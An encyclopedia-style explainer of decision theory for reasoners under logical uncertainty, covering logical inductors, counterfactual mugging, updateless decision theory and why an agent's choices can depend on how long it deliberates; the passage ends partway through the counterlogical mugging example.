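# Temporally consistent decision theory under logical uncertainty: choices that do not hang on how long a reasoner thinks

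## What are logical uncertainty and updateless choice?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything relevant to the choice. Most of it concerns agents who lack facts about the world but have unlimited computing power and reason perfectly about the facts they have. A smaller literature concerns agents with limited computing power, who can know the exact definition of a number and still be unsure what the number is. This kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty. As such an agent computes, its beliefs change, and the act that looks best can change with them, so its choice can depend on when it stops thinking. A temporally consistent decision theory under logical uncertainty would remove that dependence, so an agent at an earlier stage of thought would not want to overrule the choices it makes at a later one. There are several partial proposals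 but no complete theory.

Much of this work comes from researchers at or associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, and from the discussion forum LessWrong. It builds on a way to give probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and on a family of decision rules under which an agent judges its options by what it believed before it learned anything.

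### Uncertainty about facts that are already settled

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) begins with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. An observer might know the program but not the input, which perhaps came from a coin toss in another room. This uncertainty is empirical, because the observer has to look at the coin and can't work out how it landed by thinking. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even, the observer has all the information and lacks only the time to work out the answer. This uncertainty is logical, because it concerns a statement whose truth is already settled by logic or computation.

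Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If B is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, and a theorem follows from anything, so A implies B. A reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is a 7. If B is false, the same argument applies to its denial, and the reasoner must give B probability 0. Most people would give B a probability of one in ten, which breaks the rules of probability in either case.

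The usual defence of those rules is that they protect people from Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together lose money however things turn out. A person is safe from Dutch books exactly when their probabilities obey the rules. This standard is far too strict for mathematical statements, because a bettor would have to know all of mathematics already to meet it. If a bettor prices a bet that the digit is 7 at ten cents on the dollar, a bookmaker who has computed the digit can take the profitable side, and the bettor loses in every possible world because the digit is the same in all of them.

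In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person asked to bet money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit first to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the bet could pay. He wanted to extend the theory to account for the cost of thinking. In the same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard, under which a person has to respect a logical implication only after establishing it. This standard allows someone to assign a probability of one in ten to a particular value for an unknown digit, but it gives no reason to prefer one in ten to nine in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues start from this gap and ask what the probabilities should be before a proof is found.

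### How a logical inductor works

"Logical Induction" introduces the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them over time. The definition keeps the idea of a Dutch book but restricts who may try to construct one. This section explains the parts of the definition in order, because later proposals in decision theory use them separately.

The **deductive process** is a slow, reliable source of theorems. By day n it has produced a finite set of sentences D_n. It never withdraws a sentence, so each day's set contains the previous day's. In the standard example, D_n is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters.

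On each day n, the reasoner publishes a number between 0 and 1 for every sentence. These numbers, written P_n, are its probabilities after n stages of computation, and they also serve as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell any number of shares at the posted price.

A trader is an algorithm that issues orders each day after reading the history of prices, including that day's. On a day when "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents, one trader might buy four shares of the first, sell three of the second and sell one of the third. The orders cost $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. The trader comes out 53 cents ahead if Goldbach's conjecture is true and $1.53 ahead if it is false.

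The traders must be efficient, meaning that the time a trader takes to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Their orders must also vary continuously with the prices, which deals with paradoxical sentences. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. Continuous orders guarantee that there is a price between the trader's buying and selling prices at which it does neither.

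Judging whether a trader is winning requires valuing its shares in sentences that nobody has settled yet. The definition therefore considers every "world" that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, respects the words "and", "or" and "not", and agrees with everything in D_n. It may be mathematically impossible, provided the impossibility has not yet been discovered. A trader **exploits** the prices if the value of its holdings, taken over all days and all such worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

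Suppose the reasoner leaves "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears in the deductive process on day t, the trader exploits the reasoner, because it has never had more than t/2 dollars at risk and its profit grows by 50 cents a day from then on. A trader can also exploit prices without ever holding a share in a provable sentence. If "A or B" has a proof but neither A nor B does, ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

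A sequence of prices P_1, P_2, … meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a *logical inductor* over a deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits it. The bookmaker who has secretly computed a remote digit can still win money, but no efficient strategy can keep winning forever on a limited stake.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that some algorithm meets this standard for every deductive process, even though there are infinitely many traders and each reacts to the prices. The core of the proof considers a single trader whose strategy for the day is known. Given a list of prices, an adjustment adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, then cuts off anything above 1 or below 0. This adjustment is a continuous map from lists of prices to lists of prices, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves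 some list unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it can't profit in any world. A computer can find a list close enough to the fixed point to keep the trader's gain on day n below 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which limits its total gain to at most one dollar.

The last step is to handle all the traders at once. The construction gives each trader a budget and merges them, adding a few more every day, into one large trader that exploits any prices that some efficient trader exploits. Setting prices that the merged trader can't exploit protects the reasoner from all of them.

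### What the criterion guarantees, and when

Many desirable properties follow from this one requirement, and each is proved by showing that a trader could get rich if the prices lacked it. For example, the probability of each sentence must converge to a limit. If it did not, it would swing forever between some lower value and some higher one, and a trader could profit by repeatedly buying at the lower value and selling at the higher one. Similar arguments show that the limiting probabilities obey the ordinary laws of probability, with every theorem at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0.

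A logical inductor can assign sensible probabilities to claims before they are proved. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Each single case, "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", has a proof, but it may not be found until long after day n. A logical inductor still learns to give the nth case a probability close to 1 by day n. Where no efficient pattern exists, it relies on frequencies. If no efficient method can predict certain remote digits of pi, the probability it gives to such a digit being a 7 approaches 10%, which gives Savage's bettor a principled reason to say one in ten. A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs over its present ones, which matters when comparing choices made early with choices made late.

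These results all concern the long run. In Garrabrant and colleagues' sense, a logical inductor learns something "in a timely manner" if, for any margin of error, there is some day N after which its probabilities on the relevant sequence stay within that margin. The definition puts no limit on how large N may be. Garrabrant and colleagues call their convergence bounds poor and the algorithm impractical. They add that it is not a decision-making algorithm and does not "think about what to think about". It works through sentences on a fixed plan and cannot detect when a decision depends on one of them.

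The definition constrains early beliefs even less than slow convergence would suggest. If we replace a logical inductor's first million days of probabilities with any finite lists we like, including ones that put "1 + 1 = 3" at 99%, the altered sequence still meets the criterion. A trader can gain only a finite sum from a million days of bad prices, and if it could go on to gain without limit from the later prices, some trader could have done the same against the original. A particular algorithm may behave sensibly from the start, but the criterion does not require it. For small n, the fact that P_n belongs to a logical inductor is therefore almost no evidence about whether its probabilities are good.

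This would be a technicality if agents always chose by their latest beliefs. There is a well-known argument that they should not.

### Counterfactual mugging

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would sometimes strictly prefer to commit early to a choice other than the one it will later make. The textbook example is impatience. A person may value $100 in a week as much as $200 in two weeks, yet much prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. As the year passes, the person will come to disagree with the earlier preference without having learned anything. Economists know that discounting the future at a constant rate fixes this.

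*Updateless Decision Theory*, a community wiki article on GreaterWrong, describes a different source of inconsistency, in which the agent's information changes while its preferences stay the same. Changing the discount rate does not affect it. The article's example is counterfactual mugging.

Omega, an imaginary being that is honest and predicts people reliably, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains the arrangement and asks for the money.

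Before the toss, an agent who knows the rules can work out what each way of behaving is worth:

| | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) | Expected value before the toss | Value once tails is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

So before the toss, the agent would willingly commit to paying. After tails, it considers only the last column, and paying seems like a $100 loss. The conflict can arise even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega predicts correctly with probability p, the expected value before the toss is 5,000p − 50 dollars for paying and 5,000(1 − p) dollars for refusing, so paying is better whenever p exceeds 0.505.

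Under both leading decision theories, the agent refuses to pay. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it would bring about, and evidential decision theory rates it by how well things can be expected to go given that the agent does it. Both rely on the agent's present beliefs, and the agent now believes the coin fell tails. The theories differ on when the agent would commit to paying in advance. An evidential agent will commit at any time until it learns how the coin fell, provided it regards its decision as strongly correlated with Omega's prediction. A causal agent will commit only before Omega takes the scan it uses for the prediction, because nothing the agent does afterward can affect that scan. According to GreaterWrong, either theory can end up paying if the agent gives some probability to being the simulated copy inside Omega's prediction, a possibility the standard version of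 the puzzle sets aside.

Refusing is defensible, because the $10,000 is gone and the agent believes that paying would gain it nothing. The puzzle shows only that an agent that decides by its current beliefs will regularly do things it would earlier have paid to prevent.

### Choosing a policy

Another example makes the general point without the peculiar sacrifice that Omega demands. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a wealthy software agent that trades on the stock market, and a researcher who has its source code and can predict what it will do. The researcher has a virus that would cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once the virus is released, the agent can stop it only by paying $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay.

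Once the virus is out, an agent that reasons from what it has just observed pays the $100 million, because refusing would cost $150 million. The researcher can predict this and so releases the virus. An agent committed to refusing never faces the demand, so the better policy costs it nothing in practice. In counterfactual mugging, the agent does lose $100 half the time, which is why people disagree more about that case.

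A policy is a rule that says which action to take for each thing the agent might observe (or, in problems involving computation, might compute). Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent should pick the best policy and then do what it says for the actual observation. They point out that an agent that chooses among policies can always imitate one that reacts to its observations, since "do whatever looks best after looking" is itself a policy, but the reverse is not true. The argument is sound if policies are judged by their expected value *before* the observation, but someone who thinks the later standpoint is the right one will not accept that measure.

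A causal agent can rewrite itself at some time t to honour promises it makes to itself. It will then do well in problems that begin after t, but will still do badly in problems that began earlier. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a researcher who copied the agent's original source code before the agent could rewrite itself. The causal agent treats the old copy's behaviour as beyond its influence, gives in to the researcher's blackmail, and even declines to patch the weakness when given the chance. How well such an agent does therefore depends on when it started thinking about commitments.

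Updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, removes the need for a separate act of committing. An agent that follows it is meant to behave as though it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make, without having to list them in advance. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent chooses what looks best from a fixed earlier state of belief, the prior, without first updating on what it has seen. UDT also treats the decision as the output of an algorithm, so anyone who runs or accurately predicts the same algorithm gets the same output. What Omega does on heads therefore depends on whether the agent decides to pay on tails.

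There are two versions. E is the expected value under the prior, U is the agent's utility, o is its observation, and π is a policy that gives the action π(o) for o.

- UDT 1.0 chooses the best single action, judged by the prior: the action a for which E[U | π(o) = a] is highest. The observation tells the agent which case it is deciding for, but does not change the probabilities.
- UDT 1.1 chooses the best whole policy, judged by the prior: the π for which E[U | π] is highest. The agent then performs π(o).

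In counterfactual mugging, both pay, because a policy of paying on tails is worth $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can choose differently when the choices for different observations have to match. In an example from GreaterWrong, someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and lets it choose $10 or $20. A simulation works out what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and the agent gets nothing if the two answers differ. The best policy is clearly to choose $20 both times, but UDT 1.0 settles one answer at a time and treats the other as unknown. If its prior gives probability q to the other answer being $10, whatever this one is, then choosing $10 has an expected value of 10q dollars and choosing $20 has an expected value of 20(1 − q) dollars. The agent therefore chooses $10 whenever q is above two thirds. UDT 1.1 compares whole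 policies. Always choosing $10 is worth $10, always choosing $20 is worth $20, and the two policies that give different answers are worth nothing, so it chooses $20. Dai introduced this change as a bug fix in a February 2010 post.

### Why both versions need a prior

Both formulas are undefined until we specify the beliefs used to compute the expectation E. For an ordinary coin, these are easy to specify. Before the toss, the agent gave each side a probability of one half, and it can still use those probabilities in the calculation after it has seen tails.

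Logical uncertainty undermines this picture in two ways, one of which involves the agent's own decision. Soares and Fallenstein observe that if an agent is a deterministic program, a sufficiently accurate description of the world gives probability 0 to every action except the one it will take, and an expected value conditional on an event of probability 0 is undefined. A UDT agent can therefore compare its options by the conditional expectations above only if it is uncertain what its own algorithm will output. That output is a fact about a computation, so the agent's prior must contain logical uncertainty even in problems where the only apparent source of chance is a coin toss.

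Suppose Omega uses the parity of a distant digit of pi instead of a coin toss. An agent that obeys the ordinary rules of probability has no earlier state of uncertainty to return to, because its prior gave the true parity probability 1 from the start. A logical inductor has more than one such state. It produces a sequence of probability assignments, P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on, that remain uncertain about the digit until its computation reaches it. An updateless agent must choose by one of these assignments. The earliest leave the most questions open, but the logical induction criterion guarantees almost nothing about them.

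## What would it mean for decisions not to depend on how long one thinks?

Neither updateless decision theory nor the logical induction criterion determines which stage's probabilities P_n an updateless agent should use to make choices, so whoever builds the agent has to pick n. In a 2017 online discussion about the foundations of decision theory, the researcher Abram Demski hoped for something better and wrote that the most he had any concrete reason to expect was a temporally consistent decision theory for logical uncertainty, "without a parameter for how long to run the LI" (the logical inductor). He did not define temporal consistency, and there is still no agreed formal definition.

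### Demski's hope and Garrabrant's objection

The discussion followed a post by Demski surveying the arguments for expected utility theory, under which an agent should choose the option with the highest probability-weighted value. He pointed out that the two best-known arguments each assume what the other is meant to prove. The Dutch book argument assumes that an agent values bets by their expected utility and shows that its beliefs must then obey the laws of probability. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts with gambles whose probabilities already obey those laws and derives expected utility from four axioms about preference.

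Demski wanted a single betting argument that would justify both. He guessed that it would rule out preferences that lead an agent into situations it will predictably regret. This looked to him like a requirement of consistency over time, and it might justify updatelessness with little extra work. The next step would be to weaken the argument for agents with limited computing power, as logical induction had weakened the Dutch book argument, to get a decision theory for logical uncertainty.

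Scott Garrabrant, first author of "Logical Induction", doubted that a weakened betting argument would work for decisions as it had for belief. He thought that people already understood expected utility theory well, and that the hard part was what he called naturalized decision theory, which concerns agents who are part of the world they reason about. In his view, the argument worked for belief because logical uncertainty is, in a way, probability theory with a limit on computing power, whereas naturalized decision theory is not expected utility theory with such a limit. Even if the argument did work for decisions, he thought it would yield only preferences over worlds that contain the agent, which expected utility theory combined with logical inductors could nearly provide already. He also doubted that thinking about Dutch books had led to logical inductors, though he admitted that he did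 not really stand behind this point.

Demski replied that the foundations of expected utility were less solid than Garrabrant supposed. He also argued that an idea can be fruitful even if people notice it only after the result it explains. His example was max-margin classifiers, a family of machine learning methods whose success was explained by a theory that later led to other algorithms. He said his target was the temporally consistent theory, and that naturalized decision theory was not quite the same thing.

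Demski's follow-up post, *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, gives Garrabrant some support. In it, an agent plays a game against a bookie, who offers a series of trades and then tests whether various propositions are true, which triggers any payments that depend on them. Roughly, the agent regrets a game if it ends up no better off than if it had kept its starting position. The bookie has a "generalized Dutch book" if the agent regrets every way the game could go and is strictly worse off in at least one. Demski proves that an agent immune to such books must have preferences that fit a probability function and a utility function related by the usual expected utility formula. The result is a version of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, except that both functions may take nonstandard values, such as infinitely small ones, and the proof assumes less about the structure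 of the set of propositions. Demski conceded that nonstandard values were not a very big generalization in themselves and that this supported Garrabrant's comment, though he still had some hope for later work.

The game also leaves out the problem that temporal consistency is supposed to solve. For simplicity, Demski puts all the offers before all the tests, so the agent never chooses after learning something and has no chance to disagree with its earlier self.

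### Four readings of the goal

Demski's sentence could describe at least four different conditions. The list below is a reconstruction, and the names are only labels.

- Sameness: the agent takes the same action whatever stage it stops at.
- Endorsement: at no stage would the agent want to overrule a choice it will make at a later stage.
- Built-in timing: the theory itself determines when the agent chooses, so nobody has to supply a number.
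- Convergence: if the agent thinks for long enough, its choice stops changing.

A plain bet shows that sameness is too strong. Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if a certain distant digit of pi is a 7. An agent that has not computed the digit gives this a probability of 0.1, so it values the contract at 10 cents and refuses to buy. If it goes on to compute the digit and finds a 7, it buys. From the early stage, its options look like this:

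| Plan | Digit is a 7 (probability 0.1) | Digit is not a 7 (probability 0.9) | Expected value at the early stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | +$0.80 | −$0.20 | −$0.10 |
| Refuse for good | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Compute the digit, then buy only if it is a 7 | +$0.80 | $0 | +$0.08 |

To satisfy sameness, the agent would have to buy at every stage or refuse at every stage, ignoring its own calculation either way. Even at the early stage, before it knows the digit, it would rather not be bound this way.

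The same bet satisfies endorsement. The agent would refuse if it had to choose immediately, but it prefers to wait to choose until it has computed the digit. Endorsement is the reading that best fits the phrase "temporally consistent", and the term has that sense from here on. It allows early and late choices to differ, provided that the agent would have wanted in advance to base the choice on what it later learned.

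A theory can easily have built-in timing and still be useless. For example, it could require every agent to choose at stage 1. Nobody would then have to supply a number, but the agent would be using beliefs about which the logical induction criterion guarantees almost nothing. A theory needs a good reason for choosing at one stage rather than another, and endorsement alone does not provide one. If thinking longer has no downside, an agent considering a bet on an open conjecture might always prefer to think for one more stage and never bet. Garrabrant and colleagues list "decision rationality", which means using only enough computation on a claim for the right decision to become clear, as a feature of good reasoning, but their own algorithm lacks it.

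Demski seems to have wanted both endorsement and built-in timing, and the two are connected. If endorsement holds, more thinking never makes the choice worse by the agent's earlier standards, so the only reason to limit thinking is the time and resources it uses. If endorsement fails, the length of deliberation determines which of several conflicting choices the agent makes, so whoever sets that length partly makes the decision for the agent.

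### Why convergence is not enough

For simple bets, a logical inductor already provides convergence. Its probability for each sentence tends to a limit, so the agent's choice eventually stops changing unless the price of the bet exactly equals that limit, in which case the agent might keep switching forever.

Convergence doesn't help an agent with a deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function. This function grows so quickly that for n = 4 the position is already too large to write out in decimal. A logical inductor's probability that such a digit is a 7 will eventually go to 0 or 1, but it may stay near 10% until long after any real agent has had to choose. Convergence doesn't restrict choices made before that point, so an agent could act at random for its first billion stages and still satisfy it.

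An agent that had already finished thinking could avoid the deadline by choosing according to the limiting probabilities, written P_∞, but no program can compute them. P_∞ gives every theorem of arithmetic probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0, so a program that could approximate it to within 1/4 would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. No program can do this, by a standard result in logic.

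P_∞ is also flawed as an ideal because, although it is the limit of a logical inductor, it is not one itself. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a post on GreaterWrong, proves that no fixed set of probabilities, published unchanged every day, satisfies the logical induction criterion. P_∞ is fixed in this way.

The proof uses sentences about an infinite string of 0s and 1s that the deductive process never reveals anything about. Level 1 has two sentences, "the string begins with 0" and "the string begins with 1". Level m has 2ᵐ sentences, one for each possible sequence of the first m digits. Exactly one sentence at each level is true, so the prices at each level must add up to $1, or a trader could make a guaranteed profit.

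A trader goes through all these sentences, one a day, each day selling the shares it bought the day before and spending $1 on shares in the next sentence. Because the prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, so it never risks more than $1. But there are 1,024 sentences at level 10, and at least one of them must cost no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. When the trader reaches that sentence, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, which are worth at least $1,024 if the sentence is true. At level 20 the same dollar could be worth over a million. The trader exploits the prices because its possible gains have no limit while its possible losses do. These gains can all occur in the same world, because always following the cheaper continuation gives a single infinite string whose price at least halves at every step. Against a real logical inductor the strategy is not safe, because prices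 move and the trader may have to sell for less than it paid.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem ensures that arithmetic has suitable sentences. The post builds them from claims that stronger and stronger theories are consistent. A commenter noticed that some combinations of truth values for these claims are impossible, because if a stronger theory is consistent, so is a weaker one. They suggested using self-referential sentences instead, which repairs the proof.

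It is unclear how much this result should worry us. The trader makes unlimited gains only if the true string follows the cheap path, and no program could list that path, because P_∞ keeps the price of every computable path above some positive minimum. The post suggests that the criterion may be too strict and proposes two ways to relax it. One is to ignore gains that occur only in a set of worlds with measure zero. The other is to require the trader's wealth to tend to infinity. This trader would not meet that requirement, because even in the world where it wins, it is down $1 most of the time and only occasionally shows a huge gain. The commenter sketched an argument that a trader could still exploit constant prices under the second requirement. It could spend 1/2ⁿ dollars on the nth in a series of longer and longer conjunctions, each with a price of at most 1/2ⁿ. It would spend no more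 than $1 in total and would receive at least $1 from every conjunction if they were all true.

The logical induction criterion constrains how prices change over time as well as their limits, so an agent that removes the time parameter by setting it to infinity no longer has a logical inductor.

### What a logical inductor expects of its later beliefs

An agent will not endorse its later choices unless it trusts its later beliefs. For an ordinary Bayesian, this trust follows from the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone who will find out tomorrow about a piece of evidence e that bears on whether Miss Scarlet is a murderer. By the laws of probability,

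Pr(Scarlet) = Pr(Scarlet | e) × Pr(e) + Pr(Scarlet | not e) × Pr(not e).

Suppose the evidence has a 0.4 chance of turning up. If it does, the probability of a suspect's guilt will rise to 0.9, and if it doesn't, the probability will fall to 0.2. Today's probability must then be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. The reasoner can't expect to become more suspicious on average, because today's probability is already the weighted average of tomorrow's two possible probabilities.

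A logical inductor changes its beliefs by computing as well as by observing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems about what it expects its later beliefs to be. They use a deferral function d, which assigns to each stage n a later stage d(n), such as n + 1 or 2ⁿ. The function must be computable in time polynomial in d(n). The theorems apply to any sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, … that a program can write down efficiently.

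The first theorem, "no expected net update", is

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n[P_d(n)(φ_n)],

where ≈ means that the difference tends to zero as n grows. E_n is the inductor's expectation at stage n. Its own later probabilities are the output of a program, so it can be uncertain about them in the same way as about a digit of pi. To find the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, it averages its probabilities that the quantity exceeds 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. A more general version of the theorem replaces the sentences with any efficiently describable sequence of quantities between 0 and 1, which could be the payoffs of bets.

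This theorem does not show that a reasoner trusts its own later beliefs. The abridged version of "Logical Induction", *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), describes a reasoner that gives a sentence probability 0.5 and is certain that it will later work out the answer and then believe the opposite. The reasoner's later probability will be 0 if the sentence is true and 1 if it is false. Its expected later probability is still 0.5, so it expects no net change, but it would want to overrule every bet it was later going to make on the sentence.

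The self-trust theorem rules this out in the long run. Roughly, if the agent supposes that it will later give φ_n a probability above p, then on that supposition it already gives φ_n a probability of at least p. The exact statement is

E_n[1(φ_n) × Ind(P_d(n)(φ_n) > p_n)] ≳ p_n × E_n[Ind(P_d(n)(φ_n) > p_n)].

Here 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false, and ≳ means that any shortfall tends to zero. Ind is a softened test of whether the later probability exceeds p_n. It is 0 up to p_n, then rises linearly to 1 over a short interval of width δ_n. The widths must be positive rationals that a program can list efficiently. The thresholds p_n must also be rational, and may depend on the inductor's prices only in a continuous and efficiently computable way.

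The test has to be soft because some sentences refer to the agent's later beliefs. One example is "at stage d(n), the agent will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the agent supposes that its later probability will be 0.5 or more, it should give the sentence probability 0, because the sentence is then false. So if it could know its later probability exactly, it would be right to disagree with it. When it knows only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5. A logical inductor therefore trusts its later beliefs in general, but can still expect to do better than them on some questions about those beliefs.

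These results are impressive given how little a formal system can prove about its own reliability. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that contains enough arithmetic can't even prove its own consistency. However, like a logical inductor's other guarantees, these results hold only in the long run.

### When an advance plan and a later choice agree

An agent can trust its later beliefs and still disagree with its later choices, depending on how the payoffs work. This is easiest to see with a Bayesian who updates by conditionalization, adopting the probabilities it previously held conditional on what it has now observed. Philosophers have used betting arguments to defend both this rule and the laws of probability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.

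Let e stand for each thing the agent might observe, and let π be a policy that gives an act π(e) for each. Suppose the payoff U depends only on the state of the world and the act the agent actually takes, and that the policy has no effect on the chance of each observation. The equation about Miss Scarlet is a simple case of the tower rule, which says that an expectation equals the average of the expectations the agent will have after observing. Applied to the policy, it gives

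E[U | π] = the sum, over every e, of Pr(e) × E[U(π(e)) | e].

Each term depends on the act for only one observation, so an agent planning in advance can find the best policy by maximizing each term separately. An agent that waits until it observes e and then chooses the best act maximizes the term for e. The two agents therefore choose the same acts, except possibly when acts tie or the observation has probability 0.

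Suppose someone offers the reasoner in the murder example a contract that costs 50 cents and pays $1 if Miss Scarlet is guilty. The contract will be worth 90 cents if the evidence turns up and 20 cents if it doesn't, so buying it will gain 40 cents in the first case and lose 30 cents in the second. The best advance plan is to buy only if the evidence turns up, which has an expected value of 0.4 × $0.40 = $0.16. A reasoner who makes no plan will also buy tomorrow only if the evidence turns up. Buying today would lose 2 cents on average. In problems of this kind, free information never reduces the expected value of choosing well.

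A similar result holds for a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues state the relevant theorem in terms of expectations, but a short calculation extends it to choices. Suppose a contract costs c and pays an amount X_n between 0 and 1, and that the agent's purchase has no effect on X_n. At stage d(n), the agent buys a fraction w of the contract, where w is a soft test of whether its expectation of X_n is then above c. The theorem, which generalizes "no expected net update", gives

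E_n[(X_n − c) × w] ≈ E_n[(E_d(n)[X_n] − c) × w].

The quantity inside the right-hand expectation is never negative, because w is 0 whenever the later expectation is c or less. So for large n, the agent at stage n expects its later purchases to make no loss, apart from an error that tends to zero. By a similar calculation, it expects to gain at most the width of the soft test by buying the whole contract immediately instead. Endorsement therefore holds approximately and in the long run for ordinary bets on mathematics.

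The argument fails if the payoff depends on the whole policy. Changing the act for one observation can then change the terms for the others, but an agent that has already observed e considers only the term for e. This happens in counterfactual mugging, where the agent's act on tails also determines its payoff on heads. The argument also fails if the policy affects what the agent is likely to observe. For example, the stock-trading agent's willingness to pay leads the researcher to release the virus.

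In counterfactual mugging, even a Bayesian with unlimited computing power and complete trust in its later beliefs would want to overrule its later choice, so limited computing power does not cause this disagreement. Better probabilities, even at the earliest stages, would not be enough to make a logical inductor's choices temporally consistent in such problems. This supports Garrabrant's view that success with belief would not carry over to decision, since here the agent needs to change how it uses its beliefs to choose.

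## How can thinking longer make a reasoner choose worse?

For ordinary bets, an earlier stage has no reason to overrule a later one, because the later stage knows more. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a general proof of this idea, showing that an agent who can learn something for free before choosing should expect to do at least as well as by choosing immediately. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson came close to it in a 1931 paper. "Free" means that learning uses no money or time and forgoes no opportunities, so the theorem does not address Savage's worry about the resources that computation uses.

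### When free information can't hurt

Suppose an agent can either choose an act now or first learn which of several possible answers e is true. Choosing now is worth

the maximum, over acts a, of the sum over e of Pr(e) × E[U(a) | e].

Learning first is worth

the sum over e of Pr(e) × the maximum, over acts a, of E[U(a) | e].

The first formula uses the same act for every answer, while the second uses the best act for each, so the second can't be smaller. The philosophers Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize national income. If it picks the best tax regime for each state, total income will be at least as high as under any single regime for the whole country.

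The proof requires the probabilities and payoffs to be the same whether or not the agent looks. Ahmed and Salow's version of this condition is that making the observation must not affect anything an act's success depends on. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a simple case where this condition fails. An agent must choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, or $2 in the white box if she expected it not to. The other box is empty. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, which has an expected value of $1. If it looks, it will become confident that the predictor foresaw this and will take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents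 by the beliefs it held before looking. A causal decision theorist would therefore rather not look, even though the weather has nothing to do with the money.

The theorem can also fail because of a flaw in how the agent learns. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the position to three neighbouring numbers, but the observer can't tell which three. If the hand points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. The observer therefore becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even when it is odd, and two-thirds confident that it is odd when it is even. Suppose a bet on "odd" and a bet on "even" each cost 60 cents and pay $1. An observer who glances first always buys the losing bet. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors rules out persistent errors of this kind in the long run.

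In the three problems below, the agent's later beliefs are accurate, but it does worse by acting on them. Good's theorem doesn't apply because another party's behaviour depends on what the agent would do, or on what it would do if it knew something else.

### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces Omega's coin with a logical coin, a mathematical fact that works as a coin flip because the agent can't yet compute it. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, which is even, and asks the agent for $100. As before, if the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would pay the $100 when the digit is even. *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) calls this problem counterlogical mugging.

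Let p be the agent's current probability that the digit is odd. A commitment to pay on even is worth

10,000p − 100(1 − p) = 10,100p − 100 dollars,

which is positive when p is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%. Refusing is worth nothing. As the agent computes, the value of the commitment might change like this:

| What the agent has worked out | p | Value of committing to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the digit | 0.5 | +$4,950 |
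| Strong evidence that it is even | 0.02 | +$102 |
| Stronger evidence that it is even | 0.005 | −$49.50 |
| The digit itself | 0 | −$100 |

An updateless agent that judges the commitment by P_n will pay when n is small and refuse when n is large, so whoever sets how long it deliberates decides whether it pays.

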